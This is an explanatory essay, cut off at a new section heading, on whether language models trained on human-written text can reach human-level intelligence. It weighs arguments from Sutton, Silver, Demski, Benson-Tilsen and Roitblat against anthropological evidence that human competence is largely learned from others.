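# Can training on human-written text produce human-equivalent intelligence?

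## What text-trained models learn from, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model from August 2026, on more than 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

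Texts are outputs of human thinking. The writer worked from inputs, such as a blood test or a balance sheet, and later outcomes may or may not have confirmed what they wrote. A model in pretraining gets the output, but it gets the inputs and outcomes only where somebody wrote them down. Some researchers conclude that such training cannot produce the intelligence that produced the texts. Others think this doesn't follow, or that if it did, the same argument would count against people too.

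### Predicting the next word

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a string and a candidate token and returns the probability that the token comes next. The rest of the network is used to compute that probability.

Suppose a hospital report in the training data begins "The patient is confused and shaking, and her blood ammonia is". The model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "elevated" as the next word, 20 percent to "normal" and 10 percent to all other words combined. The doctor wrote "normal". This example is adapted from *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

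The loss for this word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the doctor had written "elevated", the loss would have been −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct word a probability of 1. Pablo Balsinde's *Parrots No More* (2025), a summary of a talk by the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, gives the training objective as the average of this loss over the words of the text.

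Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The last layer of the network gives every candidate word a score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. By calculus, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the word's probability, minus one if the word is the true one. So the score of "normal" gets an upward push of 0.80, "elevated" gets a downward push of 0.70, and the other words share a downward push of 0.10. The same calculation runs back through the network and yields a tiny change for each weight. Pretraining repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

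Two features of the procedure matter for the dispute. First, the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each word follows the earlier text. If page one of the report mentions liver disease, a network that connects liver disease with ammonia will have a lower loss than one that doesn't, so training favors medical knowledge. Second, the procedure corrects the network using the word on the page. If the doctor misread the lab sheet and wrote "normal", the weights still move toward "normal", because nothing in the procedure checks the patient's blood.

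People on both sides of the dispute tend to read too much into the phrase "next-word predictor." Claude Shannon was working on probabilistic next-word prediction in the 1950s, and for decades there have been simple programs that count which word usually follows the last two or three, which no one would credit with a doctor's expertise. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that prediction is the task that shaped the network and does not describe the computation inside it, much as evolution selected human brains for reproduction, yet people do algebra without thinking about reproduction. That seems right, but it only rebuts one bad argument that these models' intelligence is limited, and there may still be a limit for other reasons.

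### Three kinds of training

A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper asked the pretrained version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, who was president in 1880. It continued the sentence with an invented figure who entered Congress in 1887. Developers therefore train models further, and what they train them on then bears directly on the dispute.

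Another kind of training uses human demonstrations and ratings. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later training of the open model OLMo 2, shows that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the words of the assistant's reply count toward it. The model is then trained on pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked, to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. This material can be expensive. Pike (2024), in *LLMs Aren't Just "Trained On the Internet" Anymore*, cited reports that AI companies were paying a single supplier, Scale AI, more than $1 billion a year for it, with doctoral-level academics, lawyers and poets among the workers. Demonstrations and ratings are still human outputs, so if there is a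 limit to what a model can learn from human outputs, it applies to this training too.

In reinforcement learning on checked results, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, and a test, proof checker or game result shows which succeeded. In a common version, the model writes, say, eight solutions to an equation, and a program marks two of them correct. If correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct solution gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these weights. A penalty limits how far the model moves from where it started.

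The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the method as doing without human feedback. People still choose the problems and build the checker, and a network already trained on human text produces the attempts. But the correction no longer depends on what anyone wrote, so a solution that no person has thought of earns the full reward if it passes the checker.

The leading models of 2026 combine all three kinds, though some makers disclose more than others about how they do it. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it started from the pretrained network, fine-tuned separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, put each through reinforcement learning, and then trained one model to match them all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on "diverse datasets", followed by reinforcement learning that teaches the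 model to reason at length before it answers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human preferences, in addition to pretraining, for its Gemini 3 Pro family.

Even pretraining no longer uses only human-written text. Google lists images, audio and video among its pretraining data, and a video of a falling cup is closer to an input to human thinking than to a product of it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists data generated by other models alongside material from the internet.

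So the achievements of these systems do not by themselves test a claim about training on text alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had helped to prove a stronger bound on the gaps between prime numbers. Someone who argues that training on text has a ceiling can credit the reinforcement learning, while an opponent can credit the pretraining that the reinforcement learning built on.

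People disagree about how much of current systems' ability comes from pretraining and how much from later training. Piper holds that almost all of their intelligent behavior comes from the later training. A reader of the article replied that every stage still produces a next-token predictor and that nearly all the information is in the pretrained model. Arora, according to Balsinde's summary, takes a middle position, that later training mostly teaches a model to access and apply what it has already learned but also adds some conversational and reasoning skill. The GPT-2 demonstration can't settle the question because it compares a tiny model from 2019 with products that are both vastly larger and trained differently. Piper partly concedes this weakness.

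Open models allow a cleaner comparison. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, whose developers released a copy of the network after each stage of later training, so researchers can test the same network before and after each stage. One version of OLMo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no human demonstrations in between. However, these models have only 7 or 8 billion weights, so they do not show what pretraining alone would yield at the largest scale.

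### The ceiling claim

The ceiling claim is that a system trained only on human outputs cannot reach human-level intelligence. A weaker form is that such a system might match human intelligence but could not exceed it. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2023 that language models operate over "fossilized" outputs of human language and cannot understand because they lack generative models of the world. Futurism reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's top AI scientist, has long held that language models will never reach general intelligence and that machines should learn from physical data. David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers, want systems to learn from their own experience.

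The word "cannot" is doing several jobs here, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

The claim that training on text cannot produce human-equivalent intelligence may mean that it is *impossible in principle*, because the necessary information is not in the text and no amount of text or computing power would help. *The Limit of Language Models* suggests that everything humanity has written may be consistent with a set of possible universes, and that the knowledge needed to identify ours may be missing from the record. Such gaps probably exist, but people are also ignorant of whatever nobody has noticed, and they still count as intelligent. The argument therefore needs the further premise that human-level intelligence requires something missing from text.

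It may mean *out of reach in practice*. On this reading, the text might be enough for an ideal learner, but actual networks would need more text or computation than anyone will have. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page by an AI industry critic at Wellesley College, points out that the critic's four-month-old child will learn to speak without making huge numbers of requests to Wikipedia, and infers that language models do not learn as a general intelligence would. Such claims depend on current methods and costs, so they can stop being true within a few years.

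Or it may mean that text is *insufficient alone but adequate as a start*. Arora says something close to this, that next-word prediction has shortcomings which other stages of training can patch. This is by far the most modest reading, and it is compatible with everything the models of 2026 have done. A single model that was trained only on human text and matched people in every area would refute all three readings. Success by a model with further training would support the third reading without refuting the first two.

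*Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes further and argues that later training does not close the gap at all, because it refines behavior on top of token prediction and cannot add abstraction or grounded reasoning. The methods it names, instruction tuning and human feedback, also draw on human outputs. The argument is harder to make about reinforcement learning on checked results.

The weaker form already fails on one narrow task, predicting the next word, which is the task the models train on. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that language models have become much more accurate than people at this, and attributes it to better memory, both of the training texts and of the earlier words on the page. The result is therefore little evidence of general intelligence, but it does rule out the crude version of the claim, that learning from people caps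 performance at the human level in every respect.

Two general replies to the ceiling claim are common. One is that people also learn most of what they know from others, through what anthropologists call cumulative culture, so learning from human outputs cannot by itself rule out human-equivalent intelligence. The other is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the doctor already had the ammonia result, whereas the model has to work it out before seeing it.

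### What would count as human-equivalent

"Human-level intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean knowing what people know, doing tasks as well as they do, or learning and discovering as they do. A system can do one of these without another.

GPT-6 Astra scores 96 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by OpenAI's figures. In knowledge, that is at least the level of a well-trained person. The same model scores 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. Without a human score for comparison, it would be rash to say how far below a competent employee the model falls, but nobody could infer its AutomationBench score from its GPQA Diamond score.

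A model can also be good at carrying out research tasks but weak at making discoveries. Anthropic had experts test Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, on biological and chemical problems. They described it as a very reliable research partner for reviewing literature. But the company lists difficulty coming up with novel ideas and poor strategic judgment among the model's shortcomings in that field, and separately judges it "not close" to substituting for Anthropic's own research scientists.

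The infant in the Wellesley argument is the opposite case. A four-month-old could not pass any exam or hold a job, but is learning a language from a tiny fraction of the words a model needs. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean learning will rank the child above the model, and science test scores will not change their mind.

Learning can be measured, though, and the results have changed quickly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments and counts how many actions it takes to work them out. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of levels, in a run that used OpenAI's own test setup. By this measure, the system learned at roughly human speed within small artificial worlds, after it had already been through all three kinds of training.

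## The case that learning from human output cannot reach human intelligence

Silver and Sutton write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) that copying people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but that in isolation it "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. This is the weaker form of the ceiling claim. Later in the essay, they write without hedging that agents trained on human judgments "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

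Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, goes further on his own. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that nothing without goals is intelligent and that language models have no goals. Jin (2026), in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"), reports a July 2026 talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in which Sutton said that training on human data has reached its limit and cannot generate new knowledge.

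People who hold this view tend to combine four arguments: text omits information that nobody wrote down; training rewards a model for matching the text even where the text is wrong; text omits most of the thinking that led to it; and a model in pretraining never acts and observes the results. The arguments are worth separating because they support different conclusions, and one of them, taken literally, implies that a model *can* equal people.

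### Information nobody wrote down

Silver and Sutton apply this argument to future knowledge. Existing human data doesn't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because nobody understands them yet. They also think text good enough to improve a strong model is running out. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data* (August 2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers will have used all public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032.

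Theorems are a poor example, though, because a system could in principle derive them from axioms already written down, without new information. A better example is whether a new drug damages the liver, since existing papers may not settle that and somebody has to run the trial. But until the trial is done, people don't know the answer either, so the argument from future knowledge supports only a limit on how far a model could exceed them.

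Sutton makes another version of the argument, about local knowledge. He told Patel that people become useful in a job by learning about their particular part of the world, including its clients and their preferences, and that the world is too big for anyone to teach all of this in advance. He calls this the big world hypothesis. Suppose the doctor who wrote the ammonia report knows that the night staff leave blood samples standing too long, which raises the reading. If no text mentions this, a model will interpret that hospital's results worse than the doctor does.

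This does support the claim that a model "cannot equal people", at least for one job in one place. But a doctor who arrived yesterday from another hospital doesn't know about the samples either. That doctor will find out within a few weeks, and people mean this ability to find out when they call the newcomer intelligent. A hospital could also tell a model about the samples by putting a note in its context window (the text the model has available when it answers). Sutton replies that a real learner would absorb such things into its weights as it went along. This shifts the dispute from missing information to how a system learns after training.

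Training on more than text closes some of the gap, since cameras and laboratory instruments record things that writers leave out. The big world hypothesis still applies, because a fixed collection of videos also omits next year's clients. Sutton has used it to argue against synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds," he said in a podcast that The Next Web reported on, and he called any simulation of the physical world microscopic by comparison. He also objected that somebody has to choose what data to generate, which reintroduces human judgment. According to the article, his objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

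### Matching the text, mistakes included

If a doctor misreads a lab sheet, pretraining still moves the model's weights toward what the doctor wrote. Silver and Sutton apply this point to whole civilizations. An agent trained on the human thought and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things. One trained on the texts of 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained on those of 300 years ago might have appealed to Newtonian mechanics. Their last example, quantum mechanics for 50 years ago, is odd because physicists still use it. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that unless an agent can test ideas against the world in this way, even a very sophisticated one becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

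They think that human ratings have the same flaw. If an expert compares two proposed treatments and marks the more familiar one as better, training pushes the model away from the other, even if it would have cured more patients. The model cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. A person can still supply a useful signal by reporting a consequence instead of judging in advance. In one of their examples, an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it, while a user eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. They call the user's report a grounded reward, meaning a signal that comes from the environment.

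Taken at face value, the argument about mistakes cannot show that a model falls short of people. A perfect imitator of doctors would misread lab sheets exactly as often as doctors do. So the argument supports the claim that a model cannot exceed people, and it comes close to predicting that a model can equal them. Even the claim that a model cannot exceed people assumes that writers err in the same direction, because errors that differ from writer to writer may partly cancel out.

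The people who wrote the 5,000-year-old texts in the example had human intelligence, so an agent that matched their knowledge and skill would have been at the human level of its day. It might still have been unable to discover, as their descendants did, that the writers were wrong. The example therefore supports only a claim about discovery, and that claim assumes that imitating people's conclusions does not also teach a model how to revise them.

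Dearnaley (2023), *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("foom" is slang for a runaway increase in an AI's intelligence), makes the most explicit version of the convergence argument. It was written when pretraining still accounted for most of what models could do. It argues that a bigger model trained on human text becomes a more exact imitator of humans, not an imitator of superhumans. By its reasoning, a network with enough capacity to simulate someone with an IQ of 1,000 would never do so, because nobody like that wrote any of its training text. It would instead portray an average person extremely accurately.

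Dearnaley conceded that developers might get a model to extrapolate as far as an IQ of about 240. To go further, they would need agents of that level to write a new internet to train on. If the computation needed to simulate a mind grows in proportion to its IQ, and the training text has to grow in proportion to the model, as the scaling laws of the time implied, the new internet must be 2.4 times as long as the old one, and each word takes 2.4 times as much computation to produce. Writing it would therefore take 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.8, times the computation needed to simulate the writing of the first. Every further increase in IQ by a factor of k multiplies the computation by k².

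The proportionality to IQ is an assumption, and Dearnaley presents it as a generous one. The postscript is more interesting historically. It exempts mathematics, simulated physical environments and perhaps coding, because a system there can get quick and reliable feedback on whether it is right. Developers have since built much of their training on those fields. Dearnaley doubted that the exemption could cover enough kinds of work for general intelligence, and that doubt is harder to dismiss than the IQ arithmetic. Dearnaley also granted the main point at issue here, expecting models to reach human level and somewhat beyond, and argued only that runaway improvement would not follow.

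### Ceilings that later training can lift

In the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski argued over how soon machines will surpass people. Demski suggested that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the data comes mostly from humans. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as stated. He then replaced the idea of a single ceiling with a series of them, asking what the limit would be for each kind of training.

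Demski puts the limit of pretraining alone at whatever people can produce a lot of data for, by any means. That is above what one person can do in a sitting, since it includes encyclopedia articles that dozens of people revised over years. In some fields, it may also be above what any human can do. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that to predict all the chess games people typed onto the internet as well as possible, a model would have to play like Stockfish, a superhuman chess program.

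Training on human ratings raises the limit from what people can produce to what they can recognize as good. Many people who can't write a good joke can tell which of two jokes is funnier. Demski thinks the practical limit is lower than this, because the network that stands in for the raters learns only part of their judgment, and because raters often work in a hurry.

Reinforcement learning on results that a program can check does not need a human rater. The model can then improve directly only on tasks a program can check, and its improvement on other tasks depends on how much carries over.

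The next step beyond that is what an attendee at an earlier live debate, whom Demski calls TJ, described as the deductive closure of human knowledge. It includes every conclusion that follows from some combination of things people already know. If one paper reports that a compound blocks an enzyme and another reports that the enzyme drives a disease, it follows that the compound blocks something that drives the disease, even if nobody has read both papers. Demski then adds whatever a system can infer by induction. For example, a learner given that a function turns 1 into 3, 2 into 5 and 3 into 7 can guess that it doubles a number and adds one. The results of induction allow further deductions, which allow further inductions, and so on.

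These last limits are so high that they hardly limit anything. The rules of chess fit on a page, and their deductive closure includes the best move in every possible position, which nobody knows. A conclusion can follow from human knowledge even if a given system could not find it in a reasonable time. Demski's account is therefore a good argument against the claim that human data makes superhuman performance impossible in principle, but a much weaker reason to expect such performance. Demski conceded that the models of the time failed when a question about category theory, a branch of mathematics, departed slightly from the textbook. That observation is now outdated, because GPT-6 Astra has since helped to prove a new result about prime numbers.

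### The thinking behind the page

Benson-Tilsen did not think that higher ceilings answered the real objection. He thinks general intelligence probably requires several ideas about how to learn and think, which evolution found through a very long search and which researchers mostly don't have. He doubts that training can recover these ideas from text because the people who wrote it, though they had general intelligence, wrote down almost none of the relevant thinking. Mathematicians, for example, publish a proof and leave out how they found it. He treats George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov, who wrote about mathematical thinking, as the exceptions.

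Taking more careful notes wouldn't help much either, because people can't observe most of the process in themselves. Nobody has discovered by introspection how many seconds the brain takes to reabsorb serotonin. He argues that people likewise don't notice the countless small ideas they combine and drop, or the habits of mind that rule out bad options before those options become conscious. The reader sees only the ideas that are left, with leaps between them. He concludes that "the discovery process isn't trained."

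Of the four arguments, this one has the conclusion closest to "cannot equal people". On this argument, a model could know everything in the library and do a great deal of skilled work, but it could not discover things as people do. However, the absence of a process from the text does not show that training cannot produce one. Training adjusts a network until it predicts the leaps, and the network may do this by a process of its own, whether or not it resembles the mathematician's. Benson-Tilsen anticipated a similar reply, that a large enough network has some possible settings that would carry out the right process. He answered that the relevant question is which settings training actually finds. That's fair, but it is an empirical question.

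Demski offered some evidence, a paper by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write down the function's code. It had stated a rule that appeared nowhere in its training examples. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had merely attached a new name to concepts it already had, and that forming the concepts is the important part. (He thinks children mostly form their own.)

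He also says that when models do something impressive, observers should conclude in part that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Demski agreed with something like this, and it is reasonable in moderation, as chess did turn out to need less than people had thought. But if observers apply it to every success, no achievement could count against the view.

Reinforcement learning on checked results supplies some of what written text leaves out, because the model makes its own attempts, including false starts, and training favors the attempts that succeed. Benson-Tilsen knew about this training in 2025 and still gave less than a 4 percent chance that the leading companies' work would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2030. His conclusion therefore does not depend on models being trained only on text, though the argument about missing false starts largely does.

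Herbert Roitblat thinks the part of intelligence that models lack comes even earlier, in deciding what the problem is. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) lists seventeen things people contribute when a language model solves a problem, including the training data, the network design, the training task, the choice of problem and the prompt. It lists one machine contribution, adjusting parameters. Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and compares it to a runner driving nearly all of a marathon and walking across the finish line.

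The argument relies on a distinction that the psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon drew between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a clear test for a solution and defined sets of possible states and moves between them. Slowing climate change is ill-structured because people disagree about what would count as solving it and even about whether to cut emissions or build flood barriers. Roitblat argues that AI succeeds on ill-structured problems only after a person has turned them into well-structured ones.

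Roitblat also discusses insight problems, which can be solved only by seeing them differently. One example is a checkerboard with two opposite corners, both red, cut off. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the remaining 62? They can't, because every domino covers one red and one black square, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. A solver who notices this doesn't need to try one arrangement after another, as a computer could. Roitblat says that models can repeat such a solution if somebody has published it, but could not find one that nobody knows.

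The list of contributions is weaker evidence than Roitblat suggests, because people also start with a brain they did not design, and teachers set them problems for years before they choose any of their own. Adjusting parameters is a simple operation, but that doesn't mean the resulting network can do only simple things. The claim about insight is better, because it is a prediction. Roitblat correctly warns that a high test score does not reveal how a system got its answers, since it may have memorized them. That worry doesn't apply to a new theorem, because there was no answer to memorize, so the result on prime gaps counts against the prediction to the extent that the model supplied the idea. The result doesn't address the point about framing, because people had posed the question about prime gaps long before.

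Unlike the others, Roitblat's argument applies almost as much to reinforcement learning on checked results as to pretraining, because people pick the problems and write the checkers. It only supports the claim that these systems "cannot equal people" if intelligence includes choosing and framing problems, which seems right for a scientist or a manager but less obviously right for a translator.

### Acting and seeing what follows

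Sutton's main objection is that a language model doesn't learn from the results of its own actions. In a talk described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he showed a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining toys. Nobody gives the infant examples of how to move its eyes or wave its arms. It tries things and sees what happens. He told Patel that a language model instead learns from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He concludes that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

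Patel objected that a model in training predicts what comes next and updates when it is surprised. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to an action. He is right about the mechanics. When a model in pretraining predicts "elevated" and the next word is "normal", the rest of the doctor's report stays the same. Its guess doesn't change the text, so the model never finds out what a different guess would have led to. In a follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning, calling it reinforcement learning with an episode one token long. But an episode that short ends before the model's choice can affect what follows, which was Sutton's complaint.

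Sutton overstates the difference between what people say and what happens, because much of what people write is a report of what happened. A model that correctly predicts the results section of a chemistry paper has predicted the outcome of an experiment, although it did not choose the experiment and cannot run another one to check.

Sutton also claimed that models make no adjustment when something unexpected happens after training. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem will abandon a failing approach and start again. GPT-6 Astra has since added to the evidence for Patel's side, since it could hardly have worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people do without changing course when a move had a surprising result. Sutton's claim still holds in one respect, which is that such learning stays in the context window and doesn't change the weights,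 so the model doesn't keep it the way a person keeps a lesson. This limitation applies to models after all three kinds of training. It is a reason to deny that they equal people as learners, but a weak reason to deny that they equal people in knowledge or on a given task.

The complaint that models have no goal and no way to tell right answers from wrong ones applies only to training on human outputs. Reinforcement learning on checked results gives a model a goal, and Sutton granted that a model looking for a proof has one. He said mathematics is different because it involves working out consequences from assumptions, much like planning, whereas the consequences of physical actions have to be learned from the world.

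Patel's best point in the interview was that imitation prepares a model to learn from experience, because a model trained this way gets some answers right from the start. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a batch of eight attempts has a 90 percent chance of containing at least one success for training to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one batch in 125,000 will contain a success. In the others, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing.

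Sutton rejected the idea that imitation gives a model prior knowledge because, he argued, the language model framework contains no truth for such knowledge to be about. But when pressed on why developers couldn't start with a language model and then add experience, he said there was "never any reason why that has to be bad". His objection was that it has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to methods that rely on human knowledge and then lose to methods that use more computation. He said that he was speculating about the reason. This is a prediction about how researchers behave, based on the history of the field, and it does not show that text is useless as a starting point.

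A related view is that models will keep improving at some things but always remain bad at others that matter more. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* stands by this view in a June 2026 update, but calls the word "plateau" a regrettable choice. It compares such models to chess programs, which are not going to take over the world even though each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last.

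The strength of Sutton's argument depends partly on how people learn. He told Patel that supervised learning does not happen in nature, that squirrels don't go to school, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied that no squirrel has gone to the moon, and that people learn difficult skills by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed about imitation but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning", and called language a small veneer. By August 2026, according to The Next Web, he estimated that language makes up perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

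## The case that human competence is mostly inherited from other people

Many anthropologists think that people do so well because they copy what earlier people worked out, and that they are not especially good at working things out alone. This is nearly the reverse of Sutton's view of imitation. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, made the anthropologists' case for general readers in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). His thesis, as Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarize it in a sympathetic but critical review, is that humans can live in so many habitats because of the products of cumulative culture, not because individual humans are so smart.

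As a reply to the ceiling claim, the argument has four steps:

1. A person who grew up without anyone else's knowledge would achieve little.
2. Adults learned most of what they can do from other people.
3. Those other people often did not know why their methods worked.
4. So a learner can acquire human-level competence from other people's outputs.

If a method works for people who can't explain it, a newcomer can benefit from copying the method alone. The claim that people often don't know why their methods work is meant to answer the objection that a pupil inherits the teacher's understanding, and that the teacher's output would be of little use without it.

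The conclusion still goes a little further than the premises. Even if adults learned *most* of their abilities from others, the ability to discover new things could be one they didn't learn that way. The argument is therefore best read as a claim about knowing things and doing tasks. It is also about human learners, and whether it applies to machines is a separate question.

### Explorers, poisonous roots and bows

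Henrich collected stories of European explorers stranded in places where other people lived well. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), the explorers usually starved with food all around them. In 1845, Sir John Franklin took two British ships to look for the Northwest Passage. The ships froze into the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died. An article by CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, lists some of what the Inuit knew: how to hunt seals, find fresh water, build snow houses and heat them with seal-oil lamps.

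Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia with two companions in 1860 and 1861 and ran out of food on the way back. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, and wasted away despite eating their fill. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but the Yandruwandha had ways of preparing it that made it safer. They took in John King, the only one of the four men to survive.

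These men had decades of cultural training, but for other places. Their deaths are good evidence that capable adults can't replace local knowledge within months while sick and hungry, but the argument's first step requires more than that. The Franklin case is weaker still, because more than a hundred men had to find food in a country where Inuit lived in small, scattered groups, and even Inuit skills might not have saved them all.

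A better test would be to study a child with nobody to learn from. People who debate Henrich's book sometimes mention Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her isolated until she was thirteen and who never learned to speak normally. But she had also suffered severe abuse, so her case can't show the effect of missing culture alone.

Henrich's main example of people not knowing why their methods work is the preparation of manioc, or cassava, a staple root in much of the tropics whose bitter varieties release cyanide. *Epistemic Hell* (rogersbacon, 2024) reproduces a passage on the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, who scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fiber, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink and let the fiber and starch sit for two more days before baking them. The work takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day, according to a passage from Henrich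 in *Cassavas*, a MetaFilter post.

Suppose a woman only boils the root to save time. The bitter taste fades and nobody falls ill that evening. Chronic cyanide poisoning takes years to appear, and by then she has little reason to connect a relative's illness with the shortcut. Henrich concludes that someone who thinks for herself will do worse here than someone who copies faithfully. He calls such practices causally opaque, meaning that people who follow them can't see how the steps produce the result. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* introduces the term through the same example. Henrich adds that the Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian processing, and that chronic poisoning is still a health problem there.

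There are fair doubts about this case. Badly prepared manioc can also kill quickly, as it did in the mass poisonings of 2005 and 2017 that *Cassavas* mentions, so people had some immediate feedback to learn from. That could explain why they process the root at all, though not the steps that guard only against slow poisoning. One researcher reported that the disorders associated with manioc in Africa are absent among the Tukanoans, but the washing and waiting may not account for the whole difference. The populations may also differ in diet, and Amazonian peoples may have evolved a better ability to clear cyanide from the body. And even if today's cooks can't explain a step, the person who added it may have been able to.

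Bows are a clearer case because researchers can compare what the makers believe with the physics. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary in *Current Biology*, describes a study of what Hadza hunters, who are foragers in Tanzania, understand about bow design. It suggests that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. The word "complete" matters because a hunter who understands only part of what makes a bow shoot well can still use that knowledge to improve it.

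A Tukanoan girl learns in a few years, without poisoning anyone, a procedure that probably took many generations to develop. This is an example of social distillation, in which people condense what many others learned through trial and error into a form that newcomers can copy without repeating the work, such as a recipe, a tool, a rule of thumb or a text.

*Distilled knowledge is the key to progress* applies a similar idea to skyscrapers. Someone who puts up a building today uses the labor of the people on site and of everyone who worked out how to make the materials and put them together. (The essay's figures are shaky, but the idea doesn't depend on them. The essay converts the Empire State Building's seven million man-hours into 1.4 million man-days, which assumes a five-hour day.) Distillation usually leaves out the failures and often the reasons, so the resulting knowledge is quick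 to learn but hard to correct when something changes.

### Toddlers, apes and a puzzle box

If people's advantage lies in learning from others, it should appear early in life and mainly in social tasks. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

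*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts that the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and much better on the social ones. The children got about 74 percent of the social tasks right, roughly twice the apes' rate.

This result seems to support the idea that humans start with ordinary animal intelligence plus a gift for learning from others. But the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the comparison doesn't show how far each species' reasoning eventually develops. The experimenters were also human, which probably helped the children on social tasks.

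The physical tasks may be too coarse as well. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens also did about as well as apes. If such different animals score alike, the tasks may miss the kind of reasoning that matters for building a kayak.

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) compared how young chimpanzees and children aged three and four copied a demonstrator who used a stick to get a reward out of a box. She first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then into a hole in the front, which released the reward. The chimpanzees tended to copy both steps when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped the first when the box was transparent and they could see that the top hole led nowhere. The children copied the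 useless step with either box.

The children copied even the step that seemed pointless, which psychologists call over-imitation. The chimpanzees look cleverer for skipping it, but copying every step is the right approach to preparing manioc, because someone who skips every step that seems pointless will skip the necessary washing. Over-imitation explains adult skill less convincingly. The children may have copied the extra step to please the adult or because they thought it was a game, and a trainee carpenter has other reasons for copying.

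### How culture accumulates

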